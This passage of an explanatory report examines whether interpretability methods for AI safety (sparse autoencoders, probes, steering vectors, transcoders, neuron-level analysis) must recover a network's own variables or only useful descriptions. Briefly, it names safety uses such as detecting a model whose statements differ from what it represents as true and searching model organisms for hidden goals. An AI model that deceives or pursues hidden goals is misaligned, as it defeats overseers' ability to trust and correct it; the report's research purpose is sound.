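# Do safety uses of interpretability need the model's own ontology, or only a useful one?

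## What is a model's own ontology, and what is a merely useful description?

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies what happens inside a neural network. Training produces a large language model's inner workings by adjusting billions of numbers until the model predicts text well. Those numbers come without labels, so anyone who wants to explain the model has to supply the terms, such as "this part detects French" or "this part tracks whether the user is angry". AI safety researchers hope that such explanations will let people notice or correct dangerous behaviour that testing from outside would miss.

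The terms used to describe a model may correspond to the variables it computes with, or they may only be useful to people. Researchers disagree about how much safety work depends on the difference.

### Activations, features and the tools built on them

A network processes its input in layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and passes on a new one. The list that a layer produces for a given input is its *activation*, and in a language model it typically has thousands of entries. A list of 4,000 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, so the literature talks of "directions" in that space. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of the entries, and an activation can lie a long or a short way along it.

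A *feature*, such as "red" or "this is a test", is a unit into which researchers divide activations or computations to explain them. The word has no agreed formal definition. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) counts any subspace of a layer's representation as a feature and leaves its meaning to further experiment, while other researchers require a feature to make sense to people. A feature also doesn't have to match a single entry in a layer's list of activation values. If only a few features occur at a time, a network can hold more features than it has entries by giving them overlapping directions. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) discusses this arrangement under the name *superposition*.

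A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a property they have chosen. They collect activations from labelled examples, such as true and false statements, and fit a rule that separates the two groups, often a weighted sum with a threshold. A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a running model's activations to change its behaviour. If h is the activation and v the vector, the later layers receive h + αv, where α sets how much of v is added.

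Both tools start from a property that somebody has already thought of. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) does not. It is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. For an activation a and dictionary items d₁, d₂ and so on, it computes strengths z₁, z₂ and so on, most of them zero, and its training minimises

‖a − Σ zᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The left-hand term measures how badly the sum reproduces the activation. The right-hand term penalizes the use of items, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. People then look at the inputs that activate an item and name it.

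### Features of the activations and features of the model

In philosophy, ontology concerns what exists and how objects fall into categories. AI researchers use the word for the way a particular agent sorts objects into categories. *Ontology*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place, gives the example of Alice and Bob, who each group certain objects together as "chairs". Their groupings are nearly the same, so they understand each other. An AI system might group objects quite differently.

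The *model's own ontology* is the set of variables that organise a neural network's computations, if there is such a set. A *useful decomposition* is any division into features that lets people predict or change behaviour well enough for a stated task, whether or not the network computes with those features.

In January 2025 Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq, both then at the safety organisation Apollo Research, made the contrast technical by distinguishing features of the activations from features of the model. Features of the activations capture the statistical structure of the activations at a layer. One way to find them is to look for the set of features that describes the activations in the fewest bits. Features of the model are those the network uses in its computations. To find them, one would treat every feature as a node, draw an arrow wherever an earlier feature helps to compute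 a later one, and look for the set of features that makes the graph of the whole network as simple as possible. Training an SAE on a single layer targets features of the activations, because the training doesn't depend on what later layers do.

Their central example concerns coloured shapes. (Olah used similar ones in 2023, borrowing them from a 1989 work by Thorpe.) Suppose a layer represents four objects: a red square, a blue square, a red circle and a blue circle. Write r, b, s and c for four directions at right angles, standing for red, blue, square and circle. The activation for a red square is r + s, for a blue circle b + c, and so on. Suppose also that one later unit takes in the colour and ignores the shape, and that another does the reverse. Two dictionaries then compete:

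| | Separate dictionary | Combined dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Items | red, blue, square, circle | red square, blue square, red circle, blue circle |
| Error in reproducing activations | none | none |
| Items active for each object | 2 | 1 |
| Arrows to the two later units | 4 | 8 |

Both dictionaries have four items and can reproduce every activation exactly, so only the penalty on active items separates them. The combined dictionary uses one active item per activation, while the separate dictionary uses two. The formula above penalises the total strength of the active items instead of their number, but the combined dictionary still has the lower penalty. If every item has length 1, its single active item has a strength of √2, about 1.41, while the strengths of the separate dictionary's two active items add up to 2. No choice of λ reverses this order. The autoencoder therefore learns the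 four combined objects, although the network's later units use colour and shape.

Suppose the activations stay the same but the later layers now have four units, one for each object, so that one unit fires only for red squares. The combined dictionary now needs four arrows and the separate one needs eight. The model's features have switched from the separate ones to the combined ones, and an analyst who looks only at the activations can't detect the change.

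In other cases, an autoencoder learns the separate features instead of their combinations. With two groups of nine features each, and three active in each group at any time, listing the features separately takes six active entries from a dictionary of 18, while listing combinations takes nine from a dictionary of 81. A well-tuned autoencoder therefore learns the separate features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue for simple features in general on similar grounds, because a word like "sidewalktree" saves effort only until a tree appears without a sidewalk. But Chughtai and Bushnaq's objection still applies, since the network might compute with the combinations even when the separate features take fewer entries to list.

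Even in toy settings, the true features can be hard to identify. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* described an early experiment on whether the sparsity penalty leads autoencoders to learn combined features. After a reader worked through the mathematics, its author conceded that the true features of the first dataset were not the intended ones, so the autoencoder had not learned combinations there.

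Some researchers think it hardly matters whether a model's representation is described as "red square" or as "red" plus "square". They argue that a person who learns that the model represents a red square knows that it is both red and square, and can recover the effect of "red" by looking at red squares and red circles together. Chughtai and Bushnaq's side replied that the same argument would justify using the raw entries of the activation. Those entries also contain every feature in some mixture, with no error, but a human reader can learn almost nothing from them. On this view, the whole task is to work out which mixture the network uses.

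Combined features describe something the network responds to, but activations can also contain structure that plays no part in the computation. Suppose a small network computes some function f(x, y) of two numbers. In the data, every pair (x, y) lies on one complicated curve, but the network treats x and y as independent. Anyone who studies the activations will find the curve, or a transformed version of it, and may well think it important. Position along the curve predicts the output perfectly, because on this data it fixes both x and y. Yet the network doesn't use that position, and it applies the same calculation to points off the curve. Real training data contain far more regularities like this than a finite network could exploit, and many of them carry over into the activations.

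Networks also create unused structure of their own. Suppose ten neurons each compute ReLU(wx + b) with different values of w and b, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and a weighted sum of their outputs approximates x². The activations have ten dimensions, but the next step uses only one direction, the one set by the output weights. A dictionary fitted to the activations alone will probably miss that direction. Chughtai and Bushnaq conclude that a good decomposition must use information about the computation, for example from several layers at once or from the network's weights.

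### An ontology followed by a reasoner

*Deconfusing ontology in AI alignment*, an essay that doubts whether neural networks have ontologies at all, offers a more abstract definition. Treat the system as a function F from inputs to outputs. An ontology for F is a function O from inputs to some internal space, such that there is a second function R, the reasoner, with

F(x) = R(O(x))

O puts the input into the system's categories, and R draws conclusions and chooses an output. The essay requires R to correspond, parameter by parameter, to a process that looks like symbolic reasoning, such as a Bayesian network (a graph of variables linked by probabilities), so that the definition doesn't cover everything. The essay sets no formal requirements for O.

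The definition can be read loosely or strictly. Read loosely, it requires only that F can be written in this form, even if the actual computation runs quite differently. The strict reading treats F as a long chain of elementary arithmetic steps, with O as the chain up to some step k and R as everything after it. The ontology is then already in the network, and the task is to find k.

The essay raises the possibility that too many splits qualify. On the loose reading, there may be several pairs (O, R) whose ontologies do not translate into one another. On the strict reading, there may be several cutoffs, and if any k will do, there is no point in calling one of them "the" ontology. It may also be that no split qualifies, because no part of the network resembles symbolic reasoning and abstractions form all along the chain. Whether real networks have either problem is partly an empirical question.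 The essay's case rests mostly on the observation that the two-stage picture comes from human introspection and has little evidence for other minds.

The coloured shapes show a gap in the definition. One ontology returns the pair (red, square) and another returns the single label "red square". If translation requires only a one-to-one correspondence between outputs, these count as the same ontology, even though the first uses two variables and the second uses one. A comment below the essay makes the same point more generally, describing ontology as "mostly about how an agent factors its models/cognition".

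### Three demands on a description

People ask different things of a description, and it can meet one demand while failing another.

The weakest requirement for a description is that it predict behaviour, or at least the presence of some property. Probes are built to do this. Olah considers a layer with one neuron for each combination of colour and shape. A probe that adds up the neurons for red shapes detects red without error, but Olah would not say that the layer has a "red" feature. The layer's features are coloured shapes, and the probe combines them to detect red.

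A stronger demand is that editing a feature should change the output in the way the feature's description implies. Joshi and colleagues give refusal as an example. If activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, then refusal can be decoded there. If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, then they also influence refusal, at least for the prompts tested. This still doesn't show that researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism, because other routes through the network may produce the same effect. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the method supported.

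Interventions also have to work in combination. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) tests whether the joint effect of several autoencoder features equals the sum of their separate effects. The autoencoder adds its features together, but later layers can make their effects reinforce or suppress each other. The paper measures the response when subsets of features are kept or removed and the rest of the activation is held fixed.

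The strictest demand is that the description match the variables the network computes with. Such an explanation is *faithful*, meaning that it correctly describes how the network arrives at its output as well as what the output is. The combined dictionary of coloured shapes shows that a description can pass the intervention test without being faithful. Swapping "red square" for "blue square" changes the activation from r + s to b + s. The colour unit responds exactly as it should, even though no later unit computes with coloured squares.

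*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives an example of a description that predicts perfectly but fails the other two demands. The example uses a small hand-built network with four inputs, a, b, c and d, each +1 or −1. The network computes in two steps whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. In the first layer, one neuron computes ReLU(a − b − 1) and another computes ReLU(b − a − 1), so one of them gives 1 if a and b differ, and both give 0 otherwise. Two more neurons do the same for c and d. The second layer adds the four results, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU again, which gives 1 only if both pairs differ.

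The experimenters then trained a cross-layer transcoder on this network. A transcoder is a relative of the SAE that imitates what a layer computes, and in the cross-layer kind a feature can write directly to the outputs of all later layers. It reproduced the network's values on all 16 possible inputs with no active features in the second layer. Each of four features was active for one of the four input patterns for which the answer is yes, and wrote the answer straight to the output. The transcoder had replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table. Its diagram implies that the second step contributes nothing, but cutting the link between the two layers in the real network destroys the answer. The penalty for active features encourages this shortcut, since a feature that is already active can write to later layers with little added penalty.

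One reader of that work answered that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the transcoder on values other than +1 and −1. The reply was that matching requires more than correct predictions, even on every possible input. Two programs can multiply any pair of numbers correctly but work differently, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and no test of their answers will tell them apart. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is over whether a safety task ever requires knowing which program is running.

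Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a reason the distinction matters. When features only describe what an activation contains, "much can be forgiven", because an awkward set of features is harder to work with but does not mislead. But when features represent steps in a computation, a wrong mechanism may match the right one on familiar inputs and differ from it on others. Olah trained transcoders to imitate a network that computes absolute values. When a single input made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder formed a feature just for that input, though nothing in the original network corresponded to it.

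An explanation is *identifiable* if it passes the accepted tests and every incompatible explanation fails them. Reproducing activations accurately is too weak a test to identify an autoencoder's features, because any reversible scrambling of them gives the same accuracy if the decoder undoes it. Requiring sparsity rules out some alternatives but doesn't guarantee that only one candidate remains, and researchers dispute how much it narrows the choice in trained networks.

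A description can be useful without being faithful or identifiable, but only relative to a task, a range of inputs and a tolerated error. The task determines how much detail the description needs. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a two-way classifier can still work after any reversible linear mixing of the features, whereas editing a single piece of a model's knowledge requires the individual features. The range of inputs matters because of *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs on which people built a tool and those on which they use it. Position along the curve predicts the small network's output perfectly for points on the curve, but it is undefined for any other point. The tolerated error depends on the use, since a tool that misses one case in a hundred may be fine for sorting customer complaints but unacceptable for catching sabotage. Usefulness is therefore *observer-relative*,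 meaning that it depends on the purposes of whoever describes the system, and some philosophers hold that ontology is observer-relative too.

Safety researchers want descriptions of networks for five main purposes:

- steering a model, which means changing its behaviour by editing its activations;
- monitoring a model in use for dangers that people can already name, such as a request for help with a weapon;
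- detecting deception, where a model's statements differ from what it internally represents as true;
- searching for hidden goals that nobody has specified in advance, a task that researchers rehearse on *model organisms*, models deliberately trained to have a known flaw;
- supporting a claim of safety, by showing that a particular danger is absent.

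## Does a trained network have one ontology to find?

These five uses would be easier to judge if a trained network had exactly one correct description and the usual tests identified it. A large language model has too many candidate descriptions to check this directly, but a computer can try a large share of the candidates for a network with a handful of neurons.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

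Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did this for networks trained on logic gates. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. To explain such a network, researchers have to identify which simpler gates it combines to get XOR and which neurons carry them out. The team tried both looking for the neurons first and looking for the gates first.

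Looking for the neurons first means looking for a *circuit*, a part of the network that can perform the whole task. The team deleted neurons and connections in every possible combination, and in 85 cases what remained still computed XOR without error. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate by choosing a cut-off above which activations count as 1 and below which they count as 0. A reading is consistent if every gate's value follows from the values of the gates that feed it. The 85 circuits averaged 535.8 consistent readings each, or about 45,500 in all.

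An invented example shows how one circuit can have several readings. Let the inputs be a and b, and let two neurons in the first hidden layer compute n = 2a + b and m = a + 2b. The second hidden layer computes p = ReLU(n + m) and q = ReLU(n + m − 3), and the output is (p − 2q)/3, which equals XOR on all four inputs. Here are two ways to read the first layer:

| Inputs (a, b) | n | m | "Copying" reading: is n above 1.5, is m above 1.5? | "Logic" reading: is n above 0.5, is m above 2.5? |
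|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

On the copying reading, the first layer just passes on a and b, and the logic starts in the second layer, while on the logic reading, the first layer already computes "a or b" and "a and b". Both readings fit every activation the network produces, but they place the first logical step in different layers.

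Starting from the gates brings in a stricter test, because it involves interventions. Researchers run the network on one input, record the activation that supposedly carries some gate, and paste it into a run on a different input. The output should then change exactly as the algorithm's output would if that gate took the new value. In the invented example, pasting n = 0 from the input (0, 0) into a run on (1, 1) gives an output of 1. The copying reading predicts this, since it now treats the inputs as 0 and 1. The logic reading predicts 0, so it fails. (A different swap defeats the copying reading: with m = 2 from the input (0, 1) pasted into a run on (1, 0), it predicts 0 and the network gives about 0.67.)

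So the test can reject candidates, but many still passed it in the trained XOR network. Méloux and colleagues tried only two of the 56 algorithms that a network of that depth might implement, and found 159 placements that passed every swap, including at least one for each algorithm.

They call two explanations *incompatible* if these have the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way, but describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. A coarse and a detailed account of one mechanism don't conflict in this sense, because they simplify differently. But two circuits that differ by a single spare connection count separately in the totals, and a network might contain several working routes to the same answer. The figure of 45,500 therefore overstates how many substantially different explanations there are for XOR. It matters more that two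 different algorithms both passed the intervention test.

The team repeated the search on many networks, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. The circuit figures are lower bounds, because the search had to skip the densest circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

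Language models are vastly wider than these networks, which may allow more explanations, but they also perform vastly more tasks. When the team trained networks of width three on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates went from one to four, with no clear change after that. Because a language model's weights serve so many tasks, they may allow fewer alternative explanations than their number suggests. These experiments can't show which effect is stronger in a large model. The closest test used a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, only three neurons wide, contained 3,209 valid circuits. That number applies to the whole network only if the much wider early layers, which the team couldn't search, contain at least one valid circuit.

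The count also depends on which mappings between neurons and gates the researchers allow. If they allow arbitrarily complicated ones, they can fit practically any algorithm to a network.

### Dictionaries that change with size and seed

The evidence for language models is less direct. Researchers train several sparse autoencoders on the same model and check whether they learn the same features. If the features belonged to the model, an autoencoder's dictionary size and initialization shouldn't much affect which ones it finds.

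In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of different sizes. In a test they call *stitching*, they moved items from a large dictionary into a small one. Some could replace similar items in the small dictionary. Adding others improved the small autoencoder's performance, so those items must have carried information it lacked.

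Leask and colleagues also found that training a bigger dictionary, which could fix incompleteness, often produces items that aren't basic. They trained a second autoencoder on the dictionary of the first, treating each item's direction as an activation to rewrite as a sum of a few parts. This *meta-autoencoder* split an item for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", and the parts it found often matched items in a smaller dictionary. They advise researchers either to pick a dictionary size that suits the task or to look for units another way.

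The Einstein result is evidence about the dictionary more than about the network. One direction lies close to a sum of three others, but the network may still have a later circuit that retrieves facts about Einstein in particular. As with the coloured shapes, whether the network has a single Einstein feature depends on how its later layers use the activation, which the meta-autoencoder does not measure.

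Chance also affects which features an autoencoder finds. Training starts from random numbers determined by a setting called the *seed*. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), trained autoencoders that differed only in their seed. For a dictionary of about 131,000 items, trained on one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared again under a different seed. Autoencoders with a penalty on total strength, like the formula in the previous section, were more stable than those that keep a fixed number of the strongest items. A feature that disappears on retraining may still correspond to something real, since each dictionary may have captured a different part of a larger set, in which case neither is complete.

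A readable feature also need not reflect anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on transformers, the type of network behind most language models, after replacing their learned weights with random numbers. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A large language model wrote an explanation of each feature from texts that activated it, then used the explanation to predict which words activate the feature.

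In many settings, random and trained networks had similar scores, especially among the larger models. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model gibberish by giving each word a new random code every time it appeared, and the scores dropped almost to chance. They suspect that text already has a sparse structure, in which most words and topics are rare, and that a random network preserves or even amplifies this structure.

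The trained and random networks did differ on one measurement, the number of different *tokens* (words or pieces of words) that activate each item. In the trained networks this number grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers handle more abstract matters. In the random ones, items stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. So autoencoders do pick up something that training produced, but a high average readability score is poor evidence that they have.

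### Several circuits reading the same activations

A better autoencoder might improve on all of these results. Lucius Bushnaq has argued that even a perfect one could fail, because a model needn't have a single dictionary for it to find.

His example, posted on LessWrong, is a model that knows a thousand animals. Each animal has its own direction, but all the directions lie in a 50-dimensional subspace of the activation space. Those dimensions correspond to attributes such as furriness and size, so every animal is also a particular setting of the 50 attributes. Circuits that look up facts about elephants or parrots read the animal directions, while circuits that apply rules such as "a furry animal may cause trouble for people with allergies" read the attributes. The size direction might also serve circuits that deal with houses or economies.

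An activation a in this part of the space has two exact descriptions:

a = c₁f₁ + … + c₁₀₀₀f₁₀₀₀ = s₁g₁ + … + s₅₀g₅₀

Here the f's are the animal directions, the g's are the attribute directions, and the c's and s's are their strengths. Putting all 1,050 directions into one dictionary doesn't help, because using each at its proper strength gives 2a instead of a. An analyst who chooses the animal directions can diagram fact lookup simply, but a circuit that reads size needs up to a thousand small connections, one from each animal. Choosing the attribute directions simplifies the allergy rule, but each animal lookup needs up to 50 connections.

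Bushnaq's model, unlike the networks in the coloured-shapes example, uses both kinds of variable at once, and he counts both as part of its ontology. He drops the assumption, built into every autoencoder, that the model's variables must add up to its activations.

The example is hypothetical, and nobody knows how much of a real model resembles it, but it fits the Einstein result fairly well. A model could have one circuit that reads "Einstein" and another that reads "scientist", in which case neither dictionary would be wrong.

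### Dividing up the weights

If several circuits read the same activations, a researcher can try to separate the circuits by dividing up the weights. The elephant lookup and the allergy rule share activations but can use different weights, so components of the weights can add up to the network's full weights without counting anything twice.

Dan Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in January 2025 under the name *attribution-based parameter decomposition*. If W stands for all the weights of a network, the method looks for components with

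W = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + …

such that any single input needs only a few of them. Take away the rest, and the network should still give nearly the same output for that input. The method also favours components that are simple in themselves. It recovered the known mechanisms of some toy networks, though it was expensive to run and sensitive to its settings.

Weights have another advantage over activations. A weight fixes one unit's direct effect on another whatever the input, whereas an autoencoder is fitted to the texts its makers ran through the model. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread) calls weights the most natural components for a description that holds in every context, but identifies superposition as an obstacle. If one neuron contributes to several features, and to different ones in different contexts, we can't simply read off what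 its weights mean.

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, try to separate such features without running the model. They compare a neuron's weights with every word in the model's vocabulary and compute the *kurtosis* of the result, which is high when a few words stand out sharply. Neurons with one coherent meaning tend to have high kurtosis, so the method rotates the weights and looks for directions that also have high kurtosis. The method needs no data, but it still relies on an assumption about what a real unit looks like. So does attribution-based decomposition, where two quite different ways of dividing the weights might be about equally simple.

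### The return to neurons

During 2026 several groups argued that much of this untangling was unnecessary, because a model's neurons can be interpreted directly. A *neuron* here is a unit in the middle of a transformer layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Each neuron produces one number. The layer multiplies the neuron's fixed output vector by that number and adds the result to the activation that later layers take as input.

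Neurons are unusually good candidates for the model's own units. One could rotate most of a transformer's internal activations, and the neighbouring weights to match, without changing what the network computes, so the individual entries of those activations have no special status. Neurons can't be rotated this way because the network applies a non-linear function, such as ReLU, to each one separately, and mixing them beforehand would change the result. The architecture already specifies the neurons, so an analyst doesn't have to choose a seed or dictionary size to find them.

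Researchers had turned away from neurons because many seemed *polysemantic*, meaning they responded to several unrelated things. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's behaviour can be described with as few active neurons as autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control a model's answers on a standard grammar task.

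Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) went much further. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped establish the older view. The essay counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate *poles*. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

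Cammarata attributes much of the apparent muddle to the way neurons develop during training, when they add new uses related to existing ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last uses would think the combination was random. The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the image model InceptionV1, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a pointed, V-shaped contour.

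Retraining experiments support this. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were now easy to interpret. This held for versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, whereas the superposition account would predict that a small network combines unrelated things.

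The 90% figure is less certain than this suggests because, as Cammarata acknowledges, it depends on how far down into weak activations one looks and on what counts as one job. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. An earlier project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had judged about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, and the blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, objected that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not comparable. A closer comparison uses GPT-2 XL both times. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in that model. That is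 still a very large change, though better tools account for some of it.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Cammarata's colleagues tried to rely less on judgements about meaning. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass, the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%. They also traced which earlier parts of the model drive each neuron and which later parts use its output, and grouped the neuron's strong activations by the role they play. Most neurons had a single role or one that far outweighed the others.

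AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron, and the team tested whether the descriptions were predictive. Given only the description, a judge model distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is a fairly easy comparison. In a harder test, the team switched the neuron off and substituted a simulation based on the description. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage that a perfect simulation could have undone. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

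The sparsity result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested for the same pattern in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured the share of neurons a model must keep for each token if error is allowed to rise by the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, this share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons kept rose about twentyfold. Larger models are therefore sparser in proportion, but a complete account of any one prediction is longer. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needed only 7.8%, perhaps because a mixture-of-experts model has already left out most of its neurons before the count begins.

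In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic interpreted neurons by what they add to the output as well as by what activates them. They read each neuron's output vector with the J-lens and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about the Gospels, the fourth of which is attributed to John. The neuron seems to have two unrelated jobs if one looks only at what activates it, and an automated description based on that information never mentions the name.

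In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't show that each neuron has only one meaning, since a neuron may still do different things on different occasions. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes it easier to follow a concept through the model. Making a model misstate a fact usually required changing many neurons, but most of these represented something related to the fact.

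Whether the "John" neuron has one function or two depends on whether the person describing it counts a shared name as a concept. Its effect on the rest of the network is the same either way. The percentages therefore measure how well human concepts fit the network's units, and a unit that fits poorly is just as much a part of the network.

Neurons also avoid Bushnaq's problem to some extent, since one neuron can respond to "elephant" and another to "furry" without the two having to add up to the activation they take as input. But neurons may be too small to be the variables that organise a computation. In the earlier example, ten neurons jointly approximate x², and someone could describe each of them accurately and still miss the squaring. Nanda has a similar worry about neurons that look harmless separately but do something else in combination. MLP neurons also leave out attention, which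 moves information between tokens in a transformer.

### Unidentifiable, or not there at all?

The evidence that present tests can't identify the right ontology is much stronger than the evidence that there is no right ontology.

The XOR experiments are strong evidence about the tests because Méloux and colleagues knew every weight and could try every input. More data of the same kind therefore wouldn't reduce the 159 placements, and preferring the simplest explanation didn't single one out either. They suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network and give a causal reason for whatever it leaves out. Ferreira da Silva and Stefan Heimersheim are working on a new test for activations, in which they push activations along a candidate direction and measure how the rest of the model responds. The shape of the response appears to differ between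 feature directions and other directions. If several such tests, built on different principles, kept selecting the same units in a large model, that would be good evidence that the model has an ontology of its own.

Someone who doubts that a network has a single ontology can answer that these stricter standards are also choices, and that different choices will favour different descriptions. In classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different basic quantities but make identical predictions, so no experiment can decide between them. Networks may also have several equally good descriptions, and no result so far rules this out. But the fact that too many candidates pass a set of tests can't establish it, because too many would pass those tests even if one candidate were correct. The work on neurons counts somewhat against the strongest form of this doubt, since neurons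 are units given by the architecture and short descriptions of them predict how they behave on unfamiliar text.

The view that is hardest to defend is more specific. It holds that a model's ontology is a single list of basic features that add up to its activations, and that a large enough autoencoder would recover this list. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that the dictionaries autoencoders learn change with size and seed. Bushnaq's example also shows how a model could have definite variables without any such list.

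## Does steering a model require its own concepts?

Steering looks the least demanding of the five uses because people can judge it by its results. If adding a vector makes a model refuse dangerous requests without impairing its other work, the steering has succeeded, whatever the vector represents. The vector's meaning matters more when researchers use steering to learn something about a model, or when they want a capable system to pursue one of its own concepts.

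### How researchers make a steering vector

A common recipe is *contrastive activation addition*, which *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) applies to multiple-choice questions. Each question has one answer that shows the target behaviour, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later, and one that doesn't. The researcher runs the model on each question twice, once with each answer filled in, and records the activation at a chosen layer. If aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ are the two activations for question i, the steering vector is their average difference over all N questions:

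s = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

Anything the two runs share, such as the topic of the question, cancels out. The result contains the target behaviour along with anything else that differs systematically between the two sets of answers. When the researcher adds αs to the activations at that layer, a very small α has no visible effect, and a very large one makes the text incoherent.

This recipe doesn't need an inventory of the model's features, but later layers must respond to a change along s in the desired way. Many directions don't meet this condition. *Angular Steering* (2025) controls refusal by rotating activations within a plane instead of adding a vector. When two random directions spanned the plane, the rotation had little or no effect on five of six models.

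But a direction can have the desired effect without representing a concept. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on the strength applied. Hewitt also trained two vectors that steer towards different tasks, but whose sum steers towards a third, unrelated task. If each direction represented a concept and its length set the intensity, a longer vector would strengthen the same effect, and the sum of two vectors would produce both effects. These vectors were specially trained, and one made from ordinary contrasts may well behave more simply. Still, we can't conclude that a vector stands for one concept just because it steers well.

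### Reading a feature and writing it

Even if features really are directions that add up, the direction that detects a feature usually differs from the one that adds it. Take an activation with only two entries and two features, whose directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). If the features have strengths x₁ and x₂, the activation is

a = x₁(1, 0) + x₂(0.6, 0.8) = (x₁ + 0.6x₂, 0.8x₂)

Writing one more unit of the first feature means adding (1, 0). Reading the first feature takes more care, because the first entry of the activation also contains 0.6x₂. Subtracting 0.75 times the second entry removes this, so the direction that reads the first feature is (1, −0.75):

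(x₁ + 0.6x₂) − 0.75 × 0.8x₂ = x₁

Suppose a researcher trains a probe that finds this direction. It detects the first feature perfectly, so the researcher adds it to the activation to steer the model. The second entry falls by 0.75, so x₂ falls by 0.75/0.8, or about 0.94. The first entry rises by 1 even though x₂ now contributes less to it, so x₁ rises by 1 + 0.6 × 0.94, or about 1.56.

| Vector added | Change in first feature | Change in second feature |
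|---|---|---|
| Writing direction (1, 0) | +1 | 0 |
| Reading direction (1, −0.75) | +1.56 | −0.94 |

If the first feature were "French" and the second "polite", the probe's direction would make the model more French and also ruder.

A sparse autoencoder reads features with its encoder and writes them with its decoder, and the two have separate weights. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) therefore treats the decoder's directions as the features. The contrastive recipe also tends to find writing directions. If the positive examples average one more unit of the first feature than the negative examples and the same amount of the second, the difference is exactly (1, 0). If they also average half a unit more of the second feature, the difference is (1.3, 0.4), and steering with it adds both features.

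### Do readable features steer better?

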